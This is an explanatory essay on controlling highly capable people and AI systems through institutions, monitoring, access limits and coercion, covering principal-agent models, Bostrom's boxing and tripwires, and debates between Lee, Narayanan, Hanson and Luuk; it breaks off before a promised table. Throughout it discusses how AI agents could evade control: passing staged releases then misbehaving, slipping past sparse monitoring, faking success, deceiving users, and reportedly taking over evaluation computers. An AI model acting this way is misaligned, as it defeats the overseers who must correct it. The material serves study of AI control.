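# Controlling very capable people and AI systems through institutions, monitoring, restricted access and coercion

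## Agents, principals and the four means of control

Outside control means limiting what a person, an organisation or an AI system can do without relying on its good will. Constitutions, audits, locked doors and prison sentences limit people in this way. As AI systems have begun to work for long stretches by themselves, their developers have adopted the same methods. They review what the systems produce, record what they do, withhold passwords and keep a way to switch them off. These methods work fairly well when the overseer and the overseen are about equally able. People disagree about what happens when the overseen becomes much better than its overseers at achieving its goals.

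### Agents and principals

An agent is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A principal is the person or body that an agent acts for and that tries to limit the agent. In a commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who has no time to look for a house and hires somebody to view properties and negotiate. The buyer can't tell how many houses the agent visited or whether the price was the best available. The agent will never live in the house and mostly wants the fee.

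Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "agent" differently (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). In the common law, an agent acts for a principal and under the principal's control, and according to a standard 2006 summary of American agency law, a computer program could not "at present" be one. Computer scientists apply the word to anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of goals. The wider sense is better for questions of control, because whether a lock holds doesn't depend on the legal status of whoever is behind it. In a few cases, such as a prison and its inmates, the principal wants no service from the agent and cares only about limiting what it can do.

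The principal's problem is mostly a lack of information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) follows economists in dividing this problem into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is what an agent knows about itself before the work begins, such as its ability or its real aims. Hidden action is what the agent does unobserved after the work begins. AI systems present both problems, because nobody can yet determine a system's aims from its billions of parameters, and a supervisor rarely sees everything a system saw while it worked. Kolt adds that principals often hire an agent for skills they lack, and that lacking those skills makes it hard for them to check its work.

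Danaher was explaining *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom found two such relationships in any project to build a very advanced AI. The sponsors have to control the engineers they hire, which is an old problem with a large literature. The engineers have to control the system they build, which Bostrom called "the control problem".

### Capability and power

Capability is how well an agent can find and carry out ways to reach its goals, given the means it has. Power is what the agent can actually bring about, which depends on its access, resources and allies as well as its capability. A brilliant prisoner may outthink every guard and still be unable to leave the cell, while a mediocre autocrat may be bad at planning and worse at judging people but can still start a war, because an army will obey the order.

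Carlsmith's essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* draws the same distinction for AI systems, whose options depend on both their capabilities and their environment. An overseer can therefore restrict what an agent can do without making it less capable. It is harder to say how far this works, because an agent can also use its capabilities to gain power, just as a prisoner may persuade a guard to bring a telephone.

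The capability gap is how much more capable an agent is than those who try to control it. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, so the gap between it and human controllers is very large by definition.

### Options and motives

Option control limits what an agent can do, while motivation control shapes what the agent wants, so that it does not seek harmful options. Parents who worry about a medicine cabinet use option control when they lock it, and motivation control when they bring up a child who leaves it alone.

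Incentives are hard to classify as control of motives or control of options, and Danaher complained that Bostrom's treatment of them seemed to overlap with the shaping of motives. Carlsmith's framework resolves this. In it, an AI goes rogue when it values its best rogue option above its best cooperative one. An overseer can make the rogue option less likely to succeed or make cooperation more rewarding. Carlsmith counts both as option control because neither changes the AI's motives, and considers this approach more promising for systems short of superintelligence. Rauba and colleagues explain that economists who design rules for self-interested people use a similar pair of tools, a decision rule that determines which outcomes can happen and a transfer rule that attaches payments and penalties to them.

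### The four means

An institutional check is a rule or body that lets others refuse, review, reverse or punish what an agent does. One example is shareholders' power to vote out a director. Anthropic applies such checks to its AI model Claude, which writes about 90 percent of the code for the company's programming tool, Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the steps each change must go through. Automated tests run first, then separate AI reviews look for bugs and security problems, and any open finding blocks the change. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

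Monitoring is gathering information about an agent's conduct in order to notice misconduct. Ticket inspectors on trams and company auditors both do this. OpenAI also monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, another model reviews the tools the agent used and its written reasoning after each session, and passes suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitoring does not stop misconduct unless somebody acts on the findings.

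Access restriction means withholding tools, information, money, places or permissions from an agent. Many firms do not let a junior engineer change a live system without a senior colleague's approval. This makes the change a chokepoint, a step that cannot go ahead without separate authorisation. The usual advice for AI agents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers* describes around 13 hours of downtime at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after engineers used Kiro, an internal coding agent that reportedly had wider permissions than intended. Amazon blamed human misconfiguration and said that Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it acts.

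Coercion is influence by threatened or actual harm, including confinement and shutdown. For a person it may be a fine or a prison sentence. For an AI the simplest form is cutting its power. The reviewer Brian Clegg, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom had given this too little attention, since people could if necessary shut down the power station that supplies the machine. Subtler threats work only on an agent that minds the harm. Kolt cites two legal scholars, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots need not care about money, in which case the threat of a fine would not influence them.

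Principals usually combine these means, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This fails when the means share a weakness. If an auditor and a licensing board both rely on records kept by the same clerk, whoever bribes the clerk can deceive both. This is a shared failure, in which one cause defeats several checks at once.

### Bostrom's capability control methods

Much of the later writing on AI control starts from four methods that Bostrom listed in 2014. He called them capability control methods, which is slightly misleading because only stunting makes the system itself less capable. The others change its surroundings or the consequences of its choices.

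Boxing is a strict form of access restriction that puts the system in an environment where it cannot cause harm. The box may be physical, with few devices through which the machine can act and perhaps shielding against radio signals. It may also restrict information, in the extreme case by limiting the system to yes-or-no answers over a text line.

Incentive methods give a system strong reasons to avoid harmful behaviour, whatever its final goals are. It might operate among other agents who punish offenders, as people do in society, or it might depend on rewards that it would lose by misbehaving. The first arrangement resembles an institutional check, and the second combines coercion, through the threat of losing rewards, with rewards for good conduct.

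Stunting limits the system's intellectual abilities, for instance by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Of the four means, it is closest to access restriction, because in both the overseer withholds something from the system. Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, because too much leaves an ordinary, unintelligent program and too little leaves a system that can overcome its limits.

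Tripwires combine monitoring with coercion. They are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown when, for example, the system tries to break out of its box, one of its abilities grows past a threshold, or its internal processing changes suspiciously.

### When obeying pays

Incentives, penalties and detection fit together in a short piece of algebra. Suppose that misconduct gains an agent *g* if nobody notices and costs it *P* if the principal catches it, and let *d* be the chance of being caught. Count the payoff from obeying as zero. Misconduct then brings (1 − *d*)*g* − *dP* on average, and an agent that cares only about its average payoff complies when this is zero or less:

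*dP* ≥ (1 − *d*)*g*

Multiply out the right-hand side, bring the terms in *d* together, and this becomes

*d* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *P*)

This is the compliance condition. With a prize of *g* = 1 and a penalty of *P* = 4, the threshold is 1/5, so the agent obeys if it faces at least a 20% chance of being caught. At exactly 20%, its expected gain and expected loss are both 0.8, and the tie counts as compliance by convention. If the prize grows to 4 while the penalty stays at 4, the threshold rises to 50%. Doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

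Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived the same inequality for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty and might cheat on it. In his version, the chance of escaping detection must stay below a limit that falls as the gain from cheating grows relative to the sanction. His other example is ticket inspection in Munich, where the required chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine. This is the same formula because a fare dodger gains the fare (*g*) if unnoticed and, if caught, loses the fine minus the fare that an honest passenger would have paid anyway (*P*), so *g* + *P* equals the fine. With an invented fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors need to check one passenger in twenty.

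This reasoning goes back to *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in 1974. Becker assumed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. Both *g* and *P* are therefore amounts of whatever the agent itself values. Becker also reported a common belief among people with experience of the courts, that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. Under the compliance condition, likelihood has only slightly more effect. If an agent faces a 10% chance of detection, doubling the penalty doubles the largest gain it will forgo, while doubling the chance of detection multiplies that gain by 2.25. In theory, a harsh penalty can therefore replace a great deal of inspection. With *g* = 1 and *P* = 99, a 1% chance of detection is enough, provided that the principal can actually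 impose the penalty, which is doubtful if the agent might overpower the principal.

Bostrom's most elaborate incentive method uses penalties of this lopsided kind. The AI values only secret strings of numbers, which its keepers hand over one at a time and will destroy if it tries to seize them. The next string is worth 99% of all the satisfaction still open to the AI, the one after that 99% of the remainder, and so on. Bostrom supposed that the risk of losing the next string is at least 2% if the AI defects and below 1% if it cooperates, and concluded that it would always cooperate. This roughly follows from the compliance condition. Everything beyond the next string is worth at most 1% of the total, so *g* is 1, *P* is 99 and the threshold is 1%, and defecting raises the risk by more than that. Bostrom did not think the scheme was secure, since the AI might come to distrust its keepers,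 or fear that something would happen to them, and take precautions.

Rewarding obedience also lowers the threshold. If the agent gets *r* for obeying instead of zero, the threshold becomes (*g* − *r*)/(*g* + *P*). In the first example, a reward of 0.2 lowers it from 20% to 16%.

The quantity *d* is the chance of catching the whole scheme, which is easy to confuse with the share of actions that somebody checks. A scheme may need very few actions. Carlsmith's earlier essay *Option control* imagines an AI that needs five bad actions to escape, with overseers who check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5%. So *d* is at most half a percent, even if the overseers recognise every bad action they look at.

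Each of the four means changes one term in the condition. Institutional checks lower *g*, because a body that can refuse or reverse an act can remove the gain from it. Access restrictions also lower *g*, often to zero, by denying the agent the tools for profitable misconduct. Monitoring raises *d*, and coercion raises *P*.

So far the principal or circumstance has fixed all these quantities, but real agents can also change them. Avenhaus noted that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, which lowered *d* for exactly the passengers the inspections were meant to catch. A more able agent might also raise *g* by finding profitable uses for access that looked harmless, or lower *P* by putting itself where the principal cannot punish it. The dispute about controlling very capable people and AI systems is over which of these quantities an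 agent can change in its own favour as its capability grows, and by how much.

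## The view that checks used on able people will also hold AI agents

One side thinks an agent can do little to change these quantities if its principal never gives it much power. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued this in 2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. People have always hired others whose interests differ from their own. The methods they use to supervise them take resources and sometimes fail, but most people are still comfortable hiring. Lee expects much the same methods to control AI agents, and thinks some will work better on AI than on people.

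Lee was answering a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on costly human checking of AI decisions or lose to rivals who did. Lee had met a small version of this dilemma while testing Claude Code. The program asked permission before running risky commands, but he often didn't understand what the commands would do or why they were needed, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. Approving every step turned out to be a poor way to supervise an agent. He was reassured that the program could reach only the files in the folder where it was working.

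### The remedies

That folder is an example of least privilege. Employers can apply the rule only loosely to people, because an employee does many different jobs in a week and nobody can predict which files each will need. A company can start a separate copy of an AI agent for every task, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with only what the task requires. Lee says this includes no real user data in most cases. Nobody has to watch the copy closely while it works. If the result is bad, the company can delete the copy and try again with different instructions, which no employer can do with a person. In the compliance condition, the sandbox keeps *g*, the gain from misconduct, so small that *d*, the chance of detection, hardly matters.

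Eventually someone will want to use the work outside the sandbox, and for that step Lee relies on what careful software firms already do. They record every change so that they can undo it. They also run automated tests and have an experienced developer review the change, then release it in stages, perhaps to their own staff or to one percent of users first. AI can strengthen these steps by writing more tests or simulating a user, and programmers who write less routine code have more time for review.

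Undoing a change works well for code, but it can't recall leaked customer records, so it addresses only some of the harm an agent might do. Firms also apply the remedies unevenly, as the Amazon outage suggests. Lee expects such failures and thinks organisations will learn from them, but he denies that they lead towards an AI takeover.

For large decisions outside software, the remedy is to write a proposal, have it reviewed and then carry it out. Architects draw up detailed plans before a company builds a factory, and medical scientists submit a written protocol before they begin a study. Lee thinks AI will write more of these proposals and people will still insist on being able to read them. He also thinks review would improve even a brilliant proposal, because reviewers know things that its author doesn't. For example, a chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she forgot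 to mention an important goal. This is a reason to keep reviewing proposals, but it doesn't show that reviewers could spot a flaw that a much cleverer author wanted to hide.

Researchers have found that leading AI models sometimes deceive their users when they have conflicting goals. Lee accepts this but is not very worried, since organisations have long had to guard against managers with hidden motives. Rauba and colleagues point out that economists had already defined the kinds of covert misconduct that AI researchers recently named.

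### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop those capabilities from turning into power. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they work on shaping its goals instead.

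Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action will work, because they think that person will either become a rubber stamp or lose business to someone less careful. They are nearly as doubtful about leaving safety to the AI's own values. Between these two approaches, they see many methods from other fields. Engineers build circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and computer scientists can prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also oversee more capable ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that control without alignment, or without first giving the AI the right aims, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

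Supporters of this view treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be promoted. Developers can also examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for deceit. The promotion argument seems weaker than the other two. Low-stakes trials catch a system that is careless or takes orders too literally, but a deceptive system would take care to pass them.

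Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predicted that few real-world tasks would turn out like chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. They didn't expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Research mathematics now looks much more like chess. In October 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in the newsletter *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of three hours of computing allotted to each problem. This result is not evidence about persuasion, which matters more for control than mathematics does, but it makes it harder to believe that tasks like chess will stay rare.

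### Would competition put an end to review?

In reply to Bengio and Hinton, Lee first points out that many organisations could already work much faster with fewer meetings and less paperwork. Banks and hospitals keep their procedures because a serious mistake would cost them more than the extra speed would earn. The people who sign off on decisions are also protecting their own careers, since nobody fires them for asking for too much documentation. Besides, execution usually takes far longer than review. AI might one day design a factory in five minutes, but builders would still need months or years to put it up.

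This last point applies much better to factories than to software. A month of review lengthens an eighteen-month building project by about 6 percent. If an AI can write and install a program in an hour, waiting a day for a reviewer makes the job take 25 times as long. The pressure to drop review should therefore be greatest for work done entirely on computers, which is most of what AI agents do at present.

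Software firms have kept human review but reduced it, as the Claude Code team does for its less risky changes. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divided a programmer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and answering for the result. He said that AI now does most of the writing and that the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved. Mounk asked whether new companies built around AI might need less human judgment. Narayanan agreed that this was a key point of disagreement with his critics.

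Regulation may help stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that once did this, among them steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and argue that such races end once regulators make companies bear the costs. They note that cautious Waymo leads the self-driving car market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason, though a handful of companies can't establish much. They concede that regulators were slow to act on social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product. They also leave out military AI, though Bengio and Hinton's warning covered militaries, which have no regulator to make them all slow down together.

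### If superintelligence is possible

Lee writes near the end of his essay that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, or in one system rapidly improving itself until it is more powerful than everyone else combined. A reader replied that he should have said this at the top, because his methods depend on that assumption. A sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving its plans.

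Narayanan and Kapoor attach a similar condition in a footnote to their 2025 guide, which says that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture in July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless there is some such break with the past, and that he wasn't very worried about it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more worried. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI to start automating AI research and much faster progress to follow within a year or two.

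Without the doubt about superintelligence, some of Lee's remedies hold up better than others. Staged release is probably weakened the most, because an agent that understands the procedure can behave perfectly until it is released beyond the first one percent of users. Reversing a change still works if somebody notices the harm in time and the agent hasn't tampered with the records. A sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and according to Christiano, AI agents that OpenAI was testing have already taken over the computers that ran their evaluation. More secure sandboxes may be possible, and people who trust limits on access think that some would contain an agent of any intelligence.

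The slowness of the physical world is a more reliable check on AI agents, since cleverness can't make concrete set in a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally in the guide that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They mean human attackers, though an AI working against its principal presumably wouldn't have to wait for adoption either.

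### Sharing a law with stronger agents

The economist Robin Hanson defends a version of this view that allows for AI far more capable than people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), he compared future robots to immigrants. He argued that a country does well to admit capable people who obey the law, and needn't care much what else they value, because people who can get what they want by trade have less reason to take it by force. He compared humanity's position once robots are vastly more capable to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich economy.

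Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) added that peace between strangers depends mostly on their ability to make commitments and monitor important acts. Hanson therefore wanted humans and robots to live intermingled under the same institutions, so that they would form alliances with each other. He acknowledged that markets don't look after everyone, since most horses could no longer earn their keep when cars replaced them. But humans, unlike horses, would own property, and modest savings with secure property rights could support many descendants.

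The argument's weak point is its assumption that powerful robots would need a law that includes humans. They might, if seizing human property made every robot's property less secure. But societies have kept excellent property law among citizens while enslaving other people, so a law can be stable and still exclude the weak. One reader of the 2009 essay thought that fair trade had appeared only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, and that stopping powerful AIs would require many of them competing. A single dominant AI would have no equals it needed to keep the peace with.

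Another reply to *Prefer Law to Values*, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, is that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's proposal is meant for a world in which nobody can count on an AI wanting this.

### What economists' models leave out

Hanson's other argument comes from the economics of delegation. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets and their own influence until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), Hanson objected that nothing in the large literature on principals and agents supports such a disaster. Economists measure an agent's advantage by its rent, which is what it gets beyond the minimum that would make the job worth doing. They usually assume that agents are perfectly rational,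 and still find that rents are modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch looking for advisers, and wrote that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing smarter ones.

A small model of the usual kind shows what Hanson has in mind. Suppose that careful work succeeds 80% of the time and costs the agent 1 unit of effort, while idling costs nothing and succeeds 40% of the time. The principal sees only success or failure, and can pay a bonus *w* for success but can't fine the agent for failure. Careful work pays at least as well as idling when

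0.8*w* − 1 ≥ 0.4*w*

so the bonus must be at least 2.5. The agent then gets 2 on average for work that costs it 1, and its rent is 1. If a more capable agent's careful work succeeds 90% of the time, the necessary bonus falls to 2 and the rent to 0.8, as Hanson would expect. But a more capable agent may also get by better without trying. If its idling succeeds 60% of the time, the bonus rises to about 3.33 and the rent to 2.

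Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature and consulted economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that its results are too sensitive to assumptions like these to give a general answer about how much rent AI agents would extract. They also found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. So in most of the literature, Hanson's perfectly rational agent deals with a perfectly rational principal.

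More importantly, nearly all of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. If the example had a third action, a way of faking success that cost the agent nothing, always worked and ruined the principal, the bonus of 2.5 would reward fraud. The agent would get 2.5 from faking success and 1 from honest work. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such conclusions follow so directly that economists may have seen little reason to study them. He warned against reading economists' work as proof that such outcomes can't happen.

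Hanson answered in the comments that he had only placed the burden of proof on those who think AI is radically different. He argued that real principals constantly overlook things their agents could do, and that if this caused a large share of real failures, economists would have had strong reason to model it. Carlier and Davidson replied that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would make the oversights much larger than any in ordinary life. Hanson's point seems right for agents somewhat more able than their principals, since such agents are common. But it is weak evidence about a gap that no economist has observed, and more modelling wouldn't help much, because the modeller has to assume what the principal fails to foresee.

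Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect AI systems to earn unusual rents. They could earn ordinary ones, grow rich as a group and later come into conflict with people. If an agent used its wages to buy a gun and shot the principal, a calculation of rent would not include that loss.

Economists also usually assume that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong focused on this assumption in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), and answered the example of the child monarch with real cases, such as Edward V of England, who lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked the failures, and that one would need to know whether advisers depose children more often than they depose adults, but nobody in the exchange had those figures. Carlier and Davidson thought that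 contracts with AI would stay enforceable as long as people used AI, because people would stop using systems that broke their contracts. This assumes that people would notice the breaches and would still be able to stop using the systems.

### States and firms

Hinton has said that there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, offers states and large corporations as counterexamples. They know more and can do more than any individual, and a state can start a war, but people have mostly managed to direct them to their own benefit. However, Bowkis adds that individuals have done this only by getting another body of similar power to apply rewards and penalties, as when the European Union legislates against social media companies. The precedent is therefore for setting bodies of similar power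 against each other, and Bowkis suggests doing the same with AI, for instance by having two similarly capable systems argue before a human judge.

Firms and states also consist of people, each of whom can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or testify in court. If a fraud needs 50 employees and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). If 50 copies of one AI model did the same work, with the same 2% chance of reporting but all making the same choice, the chance of a report would be only 2%. In the compliance condition, adding people to an organisation therefore raises *d* for its own schemes, but adding identical copies may not.

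Real employees are less independent than this, since loyalty and fear keep whole departments quiet, and copies are less uniform because they work from different instructions and see different things. Uniformity can also help the principal, since if one copy would refuse to take part in a fraud, the others probably would too. Lee's separate sandboxes make it harder for copies to conspire, though identical agents might guess what the others would do without communicating. A principal could make the system more like a firm by mixing models from different developers and keeping people in some posts.

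Even then, the comparison with companies fails in one respect. For each step of a company's plan, there is usually an employee who understands it and can explain it to an investigator. A plan made and carried out by an AI far more capable than any person might contain steps that nobody could explain.

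## The view that limits on access and authority bind any agent, however intelligent

A principal who can't follow an agent's plan may still be able to withhold something the plan needs. Some people conclude from this that outside limits can constrain a superintelligence. They accept that such a system might exist and outthink everyone, so their view doesn't rest on the doubt that supports Lee's remedies. They want to keep *g*, the gain from misconduct in the compliance condition, close to zero at any level of capability by denying the agent access to anything it could use to do great harm.

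Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, develops this view in detail in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He argues that governments and companies should worry less about how intelligent an AI is and more about what it knows and can do.

### Intelligence, knowledge and access

Luuk first separates intelligence, knowledge and control, which people often confuse. Intelligence is skill at choosing which ideas to test. If two systems have the same information and computing budget, the more intelligent one makes proposals that pass their tests more often. Knowledge is the set of test-confirmed claims that the system can look up without running an experiment or gaining new permissions. Control, which he writes as *C*, is the set of actions the system can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical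 access. "Access" is a clearer name for this, because control in this debate usually means what a principal does to an agent.

Each of the three gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent's impact is the sum

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term covers discoveries, which require intelligence to find a new method, knowledge to build on and access to carry the method out. In the second, know-how replaces intelligence, as when a technician follows a written procedure. The third covers what an agent can do through access alone, as when a mediocre autocrat commands an army that obeys him. To show that intelligence needs knowledge, Luuk argues that Archimedes may have been as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he had no algebraic notation and nobody had yet made the measurements of light that prompted the theory.

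Access (*C*) appears in every term, so the whole sum is zero without it, whereas *KC* + *C* remains when *I* is zero. This can't prove that access is the best thing to restrict, because Luuk chose the formula's form to express that idea, and he describes it as an accounting device. Taken literally, the formula implies that perfect intelligence never raises an agent's impact by more than half (from 2 to 3, when *K* and *C* are both 1). It also describes a single moment, but a clever agent can use the little access it has to get more, so the argument needs an account of how fast access can grow.

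### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk supplies this with six conditions, in which fast means within a couple of weeks and slow means months or years:

- T1: Someone has built a superintelligent agent.
- T2: At the start, the agent either knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a) or doesn't (T2b).
- T3: If it doesn't, it learns the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns its knowledge into catastrophic access quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
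- T5: Enough knowledge and enough access together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses this ability at once (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold, along with either T2a or both T2b and T3a. Luuk grants T1 and assumes T6a for the sake of argument, and T5 is true almost by definition. To keep the conditions from being met, a principal must therefore make the agent learn or gain access more slowly.

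Luuk finds three routes to disaster. In one, a dangerous device already exists, the agent knows enough to use it, and only a thin layer of authorisation prevents it from doing so. In another, everything the agent needs is digital, so it can learn and gain access at a computer's speed. In the third, the agent has to invent a new physical technology, which means waiting for experiments. He thinks this last route can't be fast.

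He also says that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a catastrophe. An agent that takes two years to prepare is not fast by this definition, but it may be just as dangerous when it finishes.

### Waiting for experiments

Before Luuk's paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that experiments slow everyone down. He suggested asking how much extra intelligence adds when something else is in short supply. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Cells and chemical reactions have their own speed, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last. In drug development, according to Luuk, chemists typically need days or weeks to make a promising molecule, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and trials in patients take years.

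Recent AI systems fit this view. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist, a problem his team had spent most of a decade solving, which was how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. The team had not published its answer. Within two days the agent offered five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs to test against liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but neither of Peltz's did. These are very few cases, and the company picked them to show its product at its best. They do suggest that intelligence helps in choosing what to test. The agent chose better candidates, but somebody still had to test them on living cells at the usual speed. Google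 DeepMind adds that automated laboratories suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think people could not control a superintelligence, accept part of this argument. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast overall. But they think a clever enough agent could also spend less time on experiments, which correspond to the hour in the shop. It might find the answer in old data, replace one slow test with many rough ones run at the same time, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

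Luuk replies that running tests side by side doesn't shorten any single test and requires laboratories and money, which a principal can refuse to provide. He concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, though somebody would first have to build and check the instruments.

Each side has an example from physics. Yudkowsky and Soares cite general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. By then it had explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it. Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit before Einstein completed his theory, but in 1964 nobody had a machine that could detect the Higgs. So how long a superintelligence would have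 to wait for evidence would depend partly on what people have already measured. If Anyone Builds It also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished in 13 years instead of the expected 15. This saved only 13 percent of the time, though researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment.

We can't work out how long the wait would be from physical limits alone. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list limits such as the speed of light and the time it takes to build things. They add that we can't tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing one technology, specifying the AI workers and their equipment, and estimating how long they would take to develop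 it. Without such estimates for technologies that could defeat a principal, the argument from experiments supports only a delay of unknown length. Amodei expected intelligent systems to find ways round many of these limits over time.

### How much intelligence speeds up a search

Luuk also tries to calculate how much faster a more intelligent agent would be. Imagine an agent with a pool of possible next steps, of which a fraction *r* would bring progress. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best productive step, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its overall chance of picking a productive step is

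π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*

On average the agent needs 1/π(β) attempts for each success. If every attempt takes the same time, one agent's speed-up over another is the ratio of their two values of π. Suppose that one step in ten is productive, and compare an agent at β = 0.9 with one at β = 0.1:

π(0.9) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

π(0.1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The more intelligent agent needs about 1.1 attempts per success and the other about 5.3, so the speed-up is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If every step were productive, both agents would always succeed and intelligence would give no speed-up. As productive steps become rarer, the speed-up rises towards a ceiling of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

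Luuk stresses that this ceiling is the same however hard the problem is, because the less intelligent agent keeps its 10% chance of spotting the best step no matter how many useless ones surround it. But people may have no such insight into some problems, and for these their β should be zero. The speed-up is then (0.9 + 0.1*r*)/*r*, which is about 900 if one step in a thousand is productive and grows without limit as *r* shrinks. The model also gives both agents the same pool of steps, so the superintelligence can never think of a step that hasn't occurred to its rival.

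### What the chokepoints did

Luuk then simulated agents searching through 100 hypotheses. The value of confirming one hypothesis depends on others, and an agent can't test some of them until it has confirmed their prerequisites. Five of the six scenarios add useless hypotheses to the pool. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. He ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and measured how long the agents took to achieve every available gain.

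Two scenarios have chokepoints at ten hypotheses on which many others depend. Testing one of these takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives average times for the agents Luuk calls regular (β = 0.1) and superintelligent (β = 0.9).

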